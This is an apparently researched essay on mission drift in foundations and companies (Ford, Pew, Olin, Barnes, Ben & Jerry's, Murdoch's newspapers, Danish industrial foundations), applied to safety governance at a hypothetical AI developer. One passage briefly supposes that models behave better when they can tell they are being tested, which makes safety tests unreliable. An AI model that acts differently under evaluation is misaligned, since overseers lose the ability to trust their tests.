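In his December 1976 resignation letter, Henry Ford II wrote that "the foundation is a creature of capitalism" and complained that many professional staff in philanthropy seemed to have forgotten it. In Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, the historian Benjamin Soskis recounts how that phrase became famous. Newspapers mostly ignored the letter's praise for the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement".

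Historians still disagree about whether the Ford Foundation betrayed its donors. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, argues that trustees cannot depart from a donor's intent if the donor never stated any. He adds that Henry Ford II appointed the committee that wrote the new mission and had a large say in choosing the foundation's leaders. Philanthropy Daily replies by citing a 1973 dispute in which the family asked the foundation to help the Henry Ford Hospital. The foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, refused because hospitals were not part of its programme. A trustee changed Bundy's mind, and Philanthropy Daily says the hospital received a final $100 million. That figure is probably a little high, since Kienker puts the foundation's total grants to the hospital from 1950 to 1977 at $94.8 million.

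Fleishman seems right that the later trustees did nothing unlawful, because "the public welfare" covers a civil rights lawsuit as well as a museum of old machines. But the founders seem to have had narrower aims, since they sent most of the money to one museum year after year. Their successors knew this and were free to stop, because the founders had never required it. An AI developer's founders may likewise share a detailed understanding of what "safely" requires but write down only the word.

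Henry Ford II led the move away from his grandfather's causes and supported most of what the new board did in its early years, but he objected when later trustees moved away from his own priorities. So he was not simply a faithful heir who lost to unfaithful professionals. He said in 1973 that "we lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," but he could have prevented that more than twenty years earlier.

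The Ford Foundation's board now appoints trustees nominated by one of its own committees, for up to two six-year terms, according to the foundation's *Board of Trustees*. In 2019 it elected Henry Ford III, the first family member to serve since 1976. The Art of Association's *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation* reports that the foundation's newest president presents its work as a return to first principles. These principles come from the trustees' 1950 report, so in practice the second board's purpose has replaced the founders'.

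### The Pew trusts

The Pew family planned for succession much more carefully. Four children of Sun Oil founder Joseph Newton Pew created a foundation in 1948. Fiero's *The Pew Charitable Trusts* describes how they added the Glenmede Trust Company in 1956 to manage it and the family's later trusts. A "special succession agreement" governed seats on Glenmede's twelve-member board and was meant to preserve the founders' vision. Nine of the twelve members were major Sun Oil shareholders, including the four founders.

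At least one of the trusts also had a fairly specific purpose. *The Pew Charitable Trust*, by the veterans' group VVFH, quotes an aim from 1957 of teaching Americans the "values of the free market" and the "paralyzing effects of government controls". VVFH attributes these words to Pew as a whole, but they more likely come from the J. Howard Pew Freedom Trust, which J. Howard, one of the four founders, created in 1957.

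The founders died between 1963 and 1979, and the next two chairmen of the committee that chose the grants had very close ties to them. The committee replaced J. Howard Pew with Robert Dunlop, who had also followed him as president of Sun Oil. Dunlop's successor was R. Anderson Pew, a relative of the founders.

The grants changed anyway. The founders had mostly given to organisations they already knew. After a change in tax law, annual grants rose from $9.4 million in 1970 to $49.6 million in 1978, a large amount to distribute through personal acquaintance. In 1979 the committee decided to start its own projects and hire expert consultants. Thomas Langfitt, a neurosurgeon, became president in 1986. Detjen reported in *Changes At Pew Charitable Trusts* that Langfitt had replaced an accountant, and that Rebecca Rimel, a former nurse and medical school teacher, had replaced a former oil executive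 in the second-highest post. By the 1990s Pew was paying for work on forests, voter turnout and campaign finance reform.

InfluenceWatch, which is run by the conservative Capital Research Center, says that Langfitt fired 95% of the staff. The Center argues that Pew's legal obligation to the Freedom Trust's original mission ended when the seven family trusts merged into a public charity in 2003. Fiero, however, writes that the mission stayed intact while the methods changed. Some of the causes that look like later additions were the founders' own. For example, Pew began helping black colleges in 1949 at the suggestion of one of the four founders.

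Fiero's account is generous, since a trust for teaching the dangers of government control would not obviously pay for campaign finance reform. But the critics who describe a takeover leave out that a committee led by a Sun Oil executive and then a Pew let the newcomers in. The committee decided, with good reason, that it needed experts, and the experts then helped decide what to fund. The Pews guarded the appointing body, but much of the change seems to have come from the levels below it.

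Larkfield could make the same mistake. Suppose the founders' closest friends run the trust that appoints its directors, and the company grows tenfold. It makes sense for the trustees to want a chief executive who has run a company that size, and for the new chief executive to hire experienced managers. The trustees are still just as cautious, but they now hear about the hospital test from managers who have spent their careers shipping products on time.

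### A foundation that closed on purpose

John M. Olin, who made a fortune in chemicals and ammunition, wanted his foundation to defend free enterprise and limited government. When Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board, Olin concluded that his own foundation would come to be controlled by people who did not share his principles. James Piereson, the Olin foundation's executive director, describes Olin's response in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider’s Guide to Spend Down*. Olin chose trustees from among his business associates, most of them about a generation younger than he was, and made William Simon, a former US Treasury Secretary, president. He then told the trustees to spend all the money within their working lifetimes, or within about 25 years of his death.

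Olin died in 1982 and left the foundation about $50 million. It received another $100 million when his widow died in 1993. The foundation spent around $20 million a year, about three times what a permanent foundation of its size would have spent, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*. Much of the money went to conservative think tanks and to law and economics programmes at universities. The foundation closed in 2005.

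According to the USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *James Piereson*, Piereson later said that because the foundation had a fixed lifespan, "there was really never any temptation to depart from the mission". Piereson ran the foundation, so he is not a neutral judge. But Fleishman, who dislikes the campaign against permanent foundations, also calls Olin a textbook example of how much philanthropy can achieve.

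A fixed closing date helps mainly by limiting how many successors have to be chosen. If its board turned over every 14 years, as S&P 500 boards do, a foundation that lasted 25 years would replace its whole board less than twice. With the invented probabilities in the replacement model, between 84% and 90% of its trustees would still be aligned when it closed. The limit has to be short to work this well. John D. Rockefeller's advisers accepted a 100-year limit for the Rockefeller Foundation in a bill that Congress never passed. That would have allowed about seven turnovers, by which time the aligned share in the model has almost stopped falling.

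Closing causes problems even for a foundation. Piereson found it hard to keep good staff who knew their jobs would end, and the board considered paying them bonuses to stay. The foundation became reluctant to start new programmes, which can take five or ten years to mature. As the end approached, the trustees had to resist making huge gifts just to get rid of the money. The organisations that relied on the foundation had to look for other donors, and some conservatives criticised it for abandoning them, according to the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Closing the door*. Ford's trustees also considered closing in the 1970s but chose to cut budgets and staff by nearly half, Stars and Stripes (1977) reported.

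A fixed closing date would do far more harm to an organisation that has to keep operating. Suppose Larkfield's charter required it to close after 25 years. By year 20, its best engineers would be leaving for companies that weren't about to close. Hospitals would hesitate to buy software that nobody would repair in five years' time, and lenders would want their money back early. Larkfield would have less to spend on safety just when its models were most capable.

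Larkfield's models would still exist when it closed. Olin's money was gone once the trustees had spent it, but a company that closes has to delete its models, guard them or sell them, and the highest bidder may have no safety mission. Competitors would keep developing AI, with whichever of Larkfield's staff they could hire. A limited life could suit a fund that an AI developer sets up to pay for outside safety research. It is a poor way to protect the developer's own mission, unless the founders think the world would be safer without the company.

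### When the founder leaves exact instructions

The Ford Foundation's charter defined its purpose so broadly that the trustees could turn to entirely new causes without asking anyone. Trustees who want to depart from a specific instruction generally need a court's permission. Under the deviation doctrine, as defined in an American Inns of Court article on the Barnes Foundation, a judge can change one term of a trust to avoid defeating its purpose.

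Albert Barnes collected paintings by Renoir, Matisse and others. When he died in 1951, he left the collection in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, under a trust document that barred the trustees from selling, moving or lending the paintings. The document also governed opening hours, investments and the appointment of trustees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Kienker notes that it covered the guards' pay as well.

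From 1990 the trustees repeatedly asked a local court to relax these terms. The Capital Research Center reports that courts let them raise attendance from 500 to 1,200 visitors a week and hold fundraising events. By 1998 the trustees had spent the entire endowment. In 2002 they asked to move the gallery about five miles, to the centre of Philadelphia. Three local foundations promised to help raise $150 million if it moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

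Judge Stanley Ott's first opinion, on 29 January 2004, did not settle the matter. According to Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, he required the trustees to find out how much they could raise by selling art that was not on display, and whether the move made economic sense. He would allow the move only if it was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes.

On 13 December 2004 Ott approved the move. He admitted that some people would call it an "outrageous violation of the donor's trust", but he found "signals" that Barnes had expected more people to see the collection after his death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests*. ArtsJournal's *What The Barnes Decision Is Missing* reports that the order did not grant permission to hold special exhibitions at the new site, choose the opening hours freely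 or sell art from storage.

Opponents tried twice to reopen the case. In May 2008 Ott ruled that they had no legal right to bring it, as ArtsJournal's *Judge Ott Declines to Reopen Barnes Case; Appeal Still Possible* (2008) reported. In October 2011 he found no reason to revisit his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011). The new gallery opened in May 2012.

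Barnes's ban on moving the pictures held for more than fifty years after his death, while Henry Ford's museum lost its regular support within four years of Ford's death. Its exact wording also forced Barnes's trustees to give their reasons in public and to investigate smaller changes first. But Barnes's restrictions, along with long lawsuits and quarrels among trustees, helped drain the foundation's money, and this shortage became the main argument for breaking his rules. His instructions about the board were also set aside. Zaller, who opposed the move, notes in *The great Barnes shell game* that the approved plan let the five trustees add ten more.

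Larkfield's founders could write an equally exact rule, such as a three-month wait whenever a model helps a tester break into a hospital's network. A later board could not quietly reinterpret it. But if engineers learn to fix such weaknesses in a day, the rule wastes three months, and if the fix takes a year, a board could obey the rule and still release a dangerous model.

### Is drift a loss?

People who defend founders' intentions argue that trustees who accept a donor's money promise to follow the donor's terms. Henry Ford II's wife made this argument to Bundy during the hospital dispute, saying that the old man had given the foundation $3 billion that could have gone to his children. Broken promises may also discourage later donors or push them to spend everything quickly, as Olin did.

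They also worry that every generation tends to mistake its own opinions for progress. Henry Ford II wrote in his resignation letter that large institutions may turn inward over time and shut out new thinking. If he was right, a foundation that drops its founder's views may just adopt those of its staff instead of becoming more open-minded.

Critics of letting dead donors control foundations reply that facts change. Ford and Walker, a great-grandson of Henry Ford and the Ford Foundation's then president, wrote in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their estrangement* that times, perspectives and priorities all change. Fleishman adds that permanent foundations have built valuable institutions for over a century, which no donor could have planned in detail.

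Founders also make mistakes, and sometimes notice them. Olin created his foundation in 1953 and spent nearly two decades giving to Cornell, his old university, and other conventional causes. He changed the foundation's purpose after armed students took over a building at Cornell in 1969. His example is awkward for people who admire the foundation for its loyalty, because if he had died in 1968, trustees faithful to his earlier giving would have kept sending money to Cornell, and the foundation would probably never have done the work his admirers praise.

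Philanthropy Daily and Fleishman disagree about how often permanent foundations drift from their founders' aims, and neither offers a count. Philanthropy Daily says that, with very few exceptions, people who never knew the founder end up in control and may oppose the founder's ideas. Fleishman says that many of the largest and most admired foundations have not departed from their founders' intent. A fair test would take every foundation created in, say, the 1930s and compare its grants fifty years later with its founder's instructions.

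The famous cases can't replace such a test because they became famous through conflict. Newspapers report when an heir resigns or neighbours sue, but they seldom cover a foundation that keeps funding the same hospital, or one that drifts after everyone who might object has died. The famous cases could therefore make drift look either more or less common than it is.

Many who wrote this history had a stake in it. The Capital Research Center and Philanthropy Roundtable support conservative causes and have mostly documented foundations moving to the left, so a foundation that moved to the right might have gone unnoticed. On the other side, Fleishman is a former foundation executive, and Soskis discloses that the Ford Foundation has funded some of his work. The dates, board seats and grants are fairly reliable, but judgments such as "captured" warrant more skepticism.

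### When the understanding of risk improves

The argument from promises is stronger for a safety mission than for most foundations. When Ford's trustees stopped supporting a museum, they disappointed a family and a town. An AI developer that drops its safety mission breaks a promise to people who relied on that mission, including employees who joined because of it and officials who approved the company's structure. It may also endanger people who never dealt with the company. Most of these people are alive, so the objection to obeying the dead has less force.

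The argument from changed facts is also stronger for AI, because people learn about AI much faster than about museums. In 2015 OpenAI's founders could hardly have written a useful rule about agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A founder who wrote permanent safety tests into a charter would repeat Barnes's mistake of fixing the opening hours.

Founders can respect both arguments by fixing the priority and leaving the methods open. Suppose Larkfield's founders required twelve weeks of particular tests. In year six, researchers discover that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so half of those tests are nearly worthless. To serve the founders' purpose, the board would have to replace that half rather than keep it out of tradition, even though this would disobey the founders' instructions.

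A board that simply wants to sell sooner can also say that it now understands the risks better. One way to check is to see whether its changes consistently favour faster release. Directors who weigh evidence honestly can't expect in advance that the next discovery will make a model look safer, because if they did, they should already have lowered their estimate of the risk. Over many years, some discoveries should therefore make the board more cautious. If each discovery were equally likely to point either way, the chance of eight in a row favouring faster release would be 1 in 256.

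A long run of changes in one direction doesn't prove bad faith. A single advance in safeguards could justify relaxing several rules at once, and the founders may have been too afraid. If so, a board that never relaxes a rule also does harm, for example by keeping a useful medical model from patients. Outsiders should still ask to see the evidence for each change.

Judge Ott's questions to the Barnes trustees would suit such a request. Larkfield's second board would have to say which of the founders' practices it was abandoning and what it had learned since the founders adopted that practice. It would also have to explain why a smaller change would not do, such as delaying for one month instead of three or releasing the model with its hacking abilities switched off. The directors' argument about competitors and research income gave reasons for not waiting three months, but it doesn't explain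 why they chose not to wait at all.

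## What happens when an owner can change the rules for board membership?

The Ford and Pew trustees chose to change course. At Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its political activism, the independent directors stuck to their idea of the mission, but the company's owner wrote rules that disqualified them.

The Ben & Jerry's case is a close precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found only three companies where people not chosen by investors can override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper is very critical of the Ben & Jerry's directors, and Jesse Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers.

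### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. Unilever's lawyers designed an unusual board to make its bid stand out, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by the ice cream company's former directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity it funds.

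The merger agreement, which Cohen (2022), in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*, put before a court, divided the eleven seats like this:

| Seats | Who filled them |
|---|---|
| 7 "Class I" directors | Members of the old board who wanted to stay, and later whomever a majority of Class I directors named |
| 2 "Class M" directors | Meadowbrook Lane, a socially minded investment firm |
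| 1 "Class U" director | Unilever |
| The chief executive | Unilever |

Fried and Reiter count nine Class I seats and no Class M seats, using the articles the company filed that August. In both versions, Unilever chose only two of the eleven directors.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. A majority of directors could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if they reasonably judged the step would damage the brand. The board also divided up the company's charitable giving.

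Unilever kept all other powers. It only had to consult a committee of the board before hiring or dismissing the chief executive or setting their pay. If the two sides could not agree on the yearly business plan, Unilever decided. The directors could veto a licence, but they had no budget of their own.

Their seats looked secure. Terms lasted one year, but each year Unilever had to elect the candidates the Class I directors named. It could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked in writing. Ronald Soiefer, then a senior Unilever lawyer, said of the arrangement, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

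The agreement was much vaguer about who could be a director. It barred "ineligible" directors, but defined them as members of the 2000 board who obstructed the sale, such as by refusing to tender their shares. It set no maximum length of service and did not say whether anyone could add further conditions later. It left bylaw changes to Unilever and the board, and gave Unilever primary responsibility for anything not allocated to the board. Unilever could argue that these terms allowed it to write new membership rules, while the directors could respond that a rule forcing out a sitting director is a removal.

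### From the West Bank to the courts

For about twenty years, the directors and Unilever mostly settled their arguments in private. In 2008 the directors objected to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and by their account Unilever gave way.

In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company announced that it would not renew the licence held by Avi Zinger, its Israeli licensee, when the licence expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, against the directors' wishes, added a promise to stay in Israel through a different arrangement. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the conflict, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

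Before the licence expired, Unilever gave Zinger what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. Only seven people voted on the eleven-seat board, so several seats were probably empty, even though the independent directors could fill most of them.

The parties settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which buys almonds from Palestinian farmers.

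In November 2024 the directors sued again, saying that Unilever had withheld some of this money and blocked four statements about Gaza, starting with a call for a ceasefire in December 2023. Two months after that call, Unilever's chief executive told Bloomberg Television that Unilever took no position on the war but had an independent board and "sometimes they give their views", according to Fortune (2024). The directors say that in January 2025 Unilever stopped a post on the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change because it mentioned Donald Trump. Unilever denies censoring the company.

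Unilever could not dismiss the directors of Ben & Jerry's, but it could dismiss the company's chief executive, David Stever. According to the directors, a Unilever executive told Stever to "fix your board" or lose his job. In March 2025 Unilever gave the board four days to respond to its plan to replace him. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.

### The rules of December 2025

On 6 December 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake (Marrow, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum had told investors that the split would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

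About a week later, Magnum limited independent directors to nine years of service, as Jha (2025) reported in *Ben & Jerry's changes board governance rules*. Years already served counted towards the limit. Directors also had to certify that they would follow a new code of conduct. The former directors say this code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and the devices they used for social media. They also say Magnum changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any independent directors.

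Mittal, who had joined in 2008, lost her seat immediately. Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson could stay until the end of the year. The other three independent directors had served less than nine years but still had to accept the code. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two with links to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

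The rules also kept a new director out. The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, who had worked for Ben & Jerry's for seventeen years and run its global social mission. By their account, Magnum's chief executive welcomed the appointment as "excellent news". Days later, Magnum said Miller could not serve, citing bylaws it had adopted after the appointment and applied retroactively.

### Magnum's reasons

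Ben & Jerry's, by then under Magnum, said the changes were meant "to preserve and enhance the brand's historical social mission". In court, Magnum has argued that it amended the bylaws lawfully, that the new rules mostly put existing requirements in writing, and that the directors gave up the right to object when they accepted earlier amendments in 2022. It has also cited European standards on how long directors should serve. Britain's corporate governance code, for example, treats more than nine years on a board as a reason to doubt a director's independence.

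Magnum's case against Mittal is more personal. It relies on an audit of the foundation, where Mittal was a trustee, and on an investigation of her conduct. In September 2026 Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal had already sued Unilever for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported that her complaint alleges a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving.

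The former directors reply that in 24 years Unilever had never audited the foundation until the directors expanded their lawsuit. They say the audit found no wrongdoing and Unilever has refused to show them the report. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) objects that one charge was only that Mittal had failed to keep the threats against Stever secret. The former directors also say Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent position at a new, well-funded nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped the lawsuit.

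Outsiders can't judge Mittal's conduct without the audit and the investigation, but they can see that the owner's reasons fit some of the rules better than others. The code of conduct is the easiest to defend as an existing requirement, because the 2000 agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code. The term limit is very hard to defend that way, because the agreement sets no maximum length of service. Concern about one chair also doesn't explain a limit that removed two other directors at the same time. An owner worried only about long service could have counted the nine years from the day it adopted the rule, or spread the departures over several years.

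### What the court decided

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that he found neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. Two claims about missed payments survived in full. The former directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules, so no court has yet decided whether Magnum's "disqualifications" were removals.

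The merger agreement's wording helps explain the result. Individual directors can enforce its rules on removing and appointing directors, and a rejected nominee can enforce the appointment rule. Directors have no similar right to enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand. Those were promises between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, and Unilever went on to own the company and appoint its chief executive. A subsidiary is unlikely to sue its parent unless its board can order it to. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes Castel as saying that the agreement limited the board's powers and listed them "exhaustively".

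Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). These backgrounds appear to suit the mission well. Under the 2000 agreement, a majority of sitting Class I directors would have named the new directors, but by January none were left.

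The new directors may be as stubborn as the old ones. Cohen suggests judging by whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*), which is a reasonable test. Magnum says that Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). A statement that Magnum dislikes would be better evidence of the directors' independence than either remark, particularly if the board publishes it and its members keep their seats.

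### The foundation's money

The foundation's position was weaker than the board's from the start. Under the merger agreement, it would receive $1.1 million a year, adjusted for inflation and sales, for at least ten years. After that, the payments would continue as long as the foundation's activities remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Throughout, its trustees could not disparage the company, and any new trustee had to be reasonably satisfactory to Unilever. By 2025 the foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

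Unilever held back most of the money due in May 2025 until the audit ended. The former directors say it then threatened future payments unless Mittal left the foundation. They also say that in December Magnum demanded term limits for trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company. The 2000 text gives some support for restricting criticism but none for term limits, unless long-serving trustees had made the foundation unacceptable.

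In July 2026 the foundation warned that its operations were at risk unless the funding returned. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). These statements can both be true if Magnum will fund a foundation that accepts its conditions and the current trustees won't accept them. An owner in that position can wait until the trustees have to choose between keeping their seats and keeping the grants, so it doesn't need the power to dismiss them.

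### Were the directors faithful to the mission?

Fried and Reiter think the directors failed by their own standards as well as the owner's. The directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but Unilever responded by making those sales permanent.

This is partly fair. The directors started a dispute they had few means of winning, because Unilever controlled the budget, the staff and the chief executive. But they were objecting to a deal Unilever had made with Zinger, which they said it had no right to make without their consent. If they had done nothing, Zinger would probably have kept his licence and gone on selling in the West Bank. Their protest therefore did more to end their influence over later licences than to change where the ice cream was sold.

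The paper also argues that the boycott was outside the company's historical mission, which it describes as sustainability, philanthropy, support for nonprofits and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. It notes that the articles call the mission "nonpartisan". But the mission statement attached to the merger agreement also mentions eliminating injustice in "international communities" and supporting nonviolent routes to peace. The agreement calls its list of priorities illustrative and lets the mission evolve in ways consistent with its history.

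So each side can accuse the other of drift. The directors of 2021 were mostly successors, and they had turned from dairy farming and packaging to a bitter international conflict. An owner who sincerely believed that a self-perpetuating board had lost its way might want a way to correct it. But the board's decision had cost this owner money, which gave it a strong financial reason to believe that.

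### Two promises to newspapers

Rupert Murdoch twice accepted a protected body when buying newspapers. In 1981 the British government let his company buy The Times and The Sunday Times without a full competition inquiry, on conditions that included six independent directors. He needed a majority of them to approve the appointment or dismissal of an editor, and the existing independent directors had to approve any new ones.

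A year later Murdoch asked the editor of The Times, Harold Evans, to resign. Evans refused for about a week and then resigned, so the independent directors never voted on dismissing him. But in January 2013 they declined to confirm John Witherow as the paper's editor, partly because they feared that the company would merge the two titles. Witherow ran the paper as acting editor until they confirmed him that September. In 2022 the government released the company, at its request, from the 1981 conditions.

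The second promise came in 2007, when Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. The family that controlled Dow Jones wanted protection for its journalists, so the two sides set up a special committee of five. The Journal could not hire or fire its top editors without the committee's approval, and the committee's members chose their own successors. In April 2008, four months after the sale closed, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure. The committee learned of this only after he had agreed to leave. It complained publicly, and the next month it approved Murdoch's candidate.

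| Body | Who filled its vacancies | Did it stop the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors of Ben & Jerry's | The same directors, until Magnum's new rules | By their account, it stopped a factory closure in 2008, but not the Israeli deal in 2022 |
| Independent directors of The Times | The existing directors had to approve new ones | Not in 1982, but it delayed an appointment by eight months in 2013 |
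| Special committee at Dow Jones | Its own members | Not in 2008 |

All three bodies had a say in choosing their successors, but none had a reliable way to stop a determined owner. The newspaper protections applied when an owner dismissed an editor, so the owner obtained the editor's resignation instead. Magnum avoided the Ben & Jerry's protection, which applied when the owner removed a director, by declaring directors ineligible. The independent directors of The Times did best in 2013, when the company needed their formal approval and they could withhold it.

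### How the same thing could happen at an AI developer

Suppose a large software company buys Larkfield and promises never to remove its five safety directors, who choose their own successors and can veto a release. The owner adds two directors of its own. Some years later the safety directors veto a model because of another hospital finding. They have served for 12, 11, 10, 5 and 2 years. The owner keeps its promise and changes the bylaws instead:

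| New rule | Safety directors left |
|---|---|
| Nobody may serve more than nine years, including past years | 2 |
| Directors must sign a code that forbids public criticism of Larkfield's products, and one refuses | 1 |
| New directors must have managed a large business, and the owner decides who qualifies | 1, with four seats empty |
| Three directors make a quorum, whoever appointed them | 1, who loses every vote 2–1 |

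Larkfield's owner has not removed any directors, at least as the owner uses the word "remove", and the company's charter still says that it develops AI safely. But the term limit also counts past service. If it had counted only future service, all five directors could have stayed for another nine years. Whether term limits are a good idea is a separate question from who may impose them, and on whom.

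The owner could also leave the board's membership unchanged and cut its funding. If the safety directors pay outside testers from a budget that the owner approves each year, the owner can halve that budget and tell the directors to rely on Larkfield's own staff. The directors would keep their veto but might never learn of the next finding.

Outside investors can't elect a majority of the board at OpenAI or Anthropic, so insiders are best placed to rewrite the eligibility rules there. OpenAI's company board, for example, already decides which of its members count as independent.

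## Where has a mission outlasted several generations of directors?

At Ben & Jerry's, the owner and the independent directors disagreed about the mission, and the owner could change the rules for board membership. An industrial foundation, a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business, avoids this conflict by being the owner. Usually the founder gave it the shares late in life. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s, so most of the people who have run it never met its founder.

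In Denmark, industrial foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies, as Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*.

### How a foundation keeps control

The founder picks the foundation's first board, and after that the directors usually elect their own successors. The foundation uses its shareholder votes to elect the company's directors.

Nobody can buy the foundation, because it has no shares. Nor can anyone take control of the company by buying its shares if the foundation has most of the votes and won't sell. For example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It has 77% of the votes but only about 28% of the capital (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*). Its A shares carry ten votes each. An investor who bought every other share would own about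 72% of the company but have only 23% of the votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* oblige its directors to block any sale of the A shares. But the directors may give up control during a merger or a sale of new shares if two-thirds of them think the business needs it to stay competitive and the Danish authorities agree. As at Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, the rules protect much better against outsiders than against insiders.

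Very few people can discipline a foundation's directors. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, the Danish regulator checks that foundations obey the law and their charters but can replace directors only for gross violations. Private citizens generally can't sue over bad management. The directors receive fixed pay and no shares, and their average age is 64, so few are trying to impress a future employer.

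Foundation-owned companies in Denmark are about as profitable as others, even though economists would normally expect such directors to run companies badly. Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 of these companies and found better results where a foundation's structure encouraged its directors to think like the company's owner. One explanation is that these directors judge managers more objectively. Another, which Hansmann and Thomsen find more promising, is that they identify with the founder and see themselves as the founder's stand-ins. The second would be the helpful kind of socialisation, in which successors adopt the founder's priorities, but the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

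The founder's priority was usually the company itself. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation and development of the Hempel companies first and charity second. Directors who protect sales are therefore serving the mission, and a foundation like Hempel's seldom faces a choice like the one Larkfield's directors had to make between a safer release and $300 million.

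### What the Danish data show

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of these companies' stability. It followed 394 non-financial companies that foundations controlled in 2003, using data up to 2012, and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year. It also compared them separately with large companies and with family firms, defined as those in which a family owned at least 5%. The figures below adjust for differences in size, profitability and industry.

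| Measure | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 percentage points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Odds of closing or disappearing in a merger | About 36% lower | No clear difference |
| Top managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per company | 0.03 fewer, a weak result |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money | 11 percentage points higher | 6 points higher |

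Managers usually left foundation-owned companies less often than other companies, but this difference disappeared after a year of losses, when they also left more often than managers of family firms did. So the foundations don't seem to protect executives regardless of performance, unlike the heavily co-opted boards that Coles and colleagues studied. But the data don't distinguish resignations from firings, and they cover executives, not directors.

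Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. This comparison favors foundation-owned companies, because founders usually set up a foundation when the company is already about 30 years old, and companies that fail early never get one. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked only at companies that had reached 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

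This comparison is fairer, but it still favours foundations. A company that was 50 years old when its founder gave it to a foundation can't have failed at 40. Founders also probably choose this structure for strong companies with good long-term prospects, and Thomsen and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the difference. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, gave the research project grants, which the journal disclosed only in a later correction (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019, *Corrigendum*). This funding is a reason to want other researchers to replicate the results, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

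A company can also survive while abandoning its mission. Larkfield was still in business after nine years, and richer than ever, when its second board released the model. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* gives slightly more relevant evidence because it examines conduct rather than survival. It reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. But those ratings reflect the raters' standards, which may have little to do with what a particular founder wanted.

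### Carlsberg's professors

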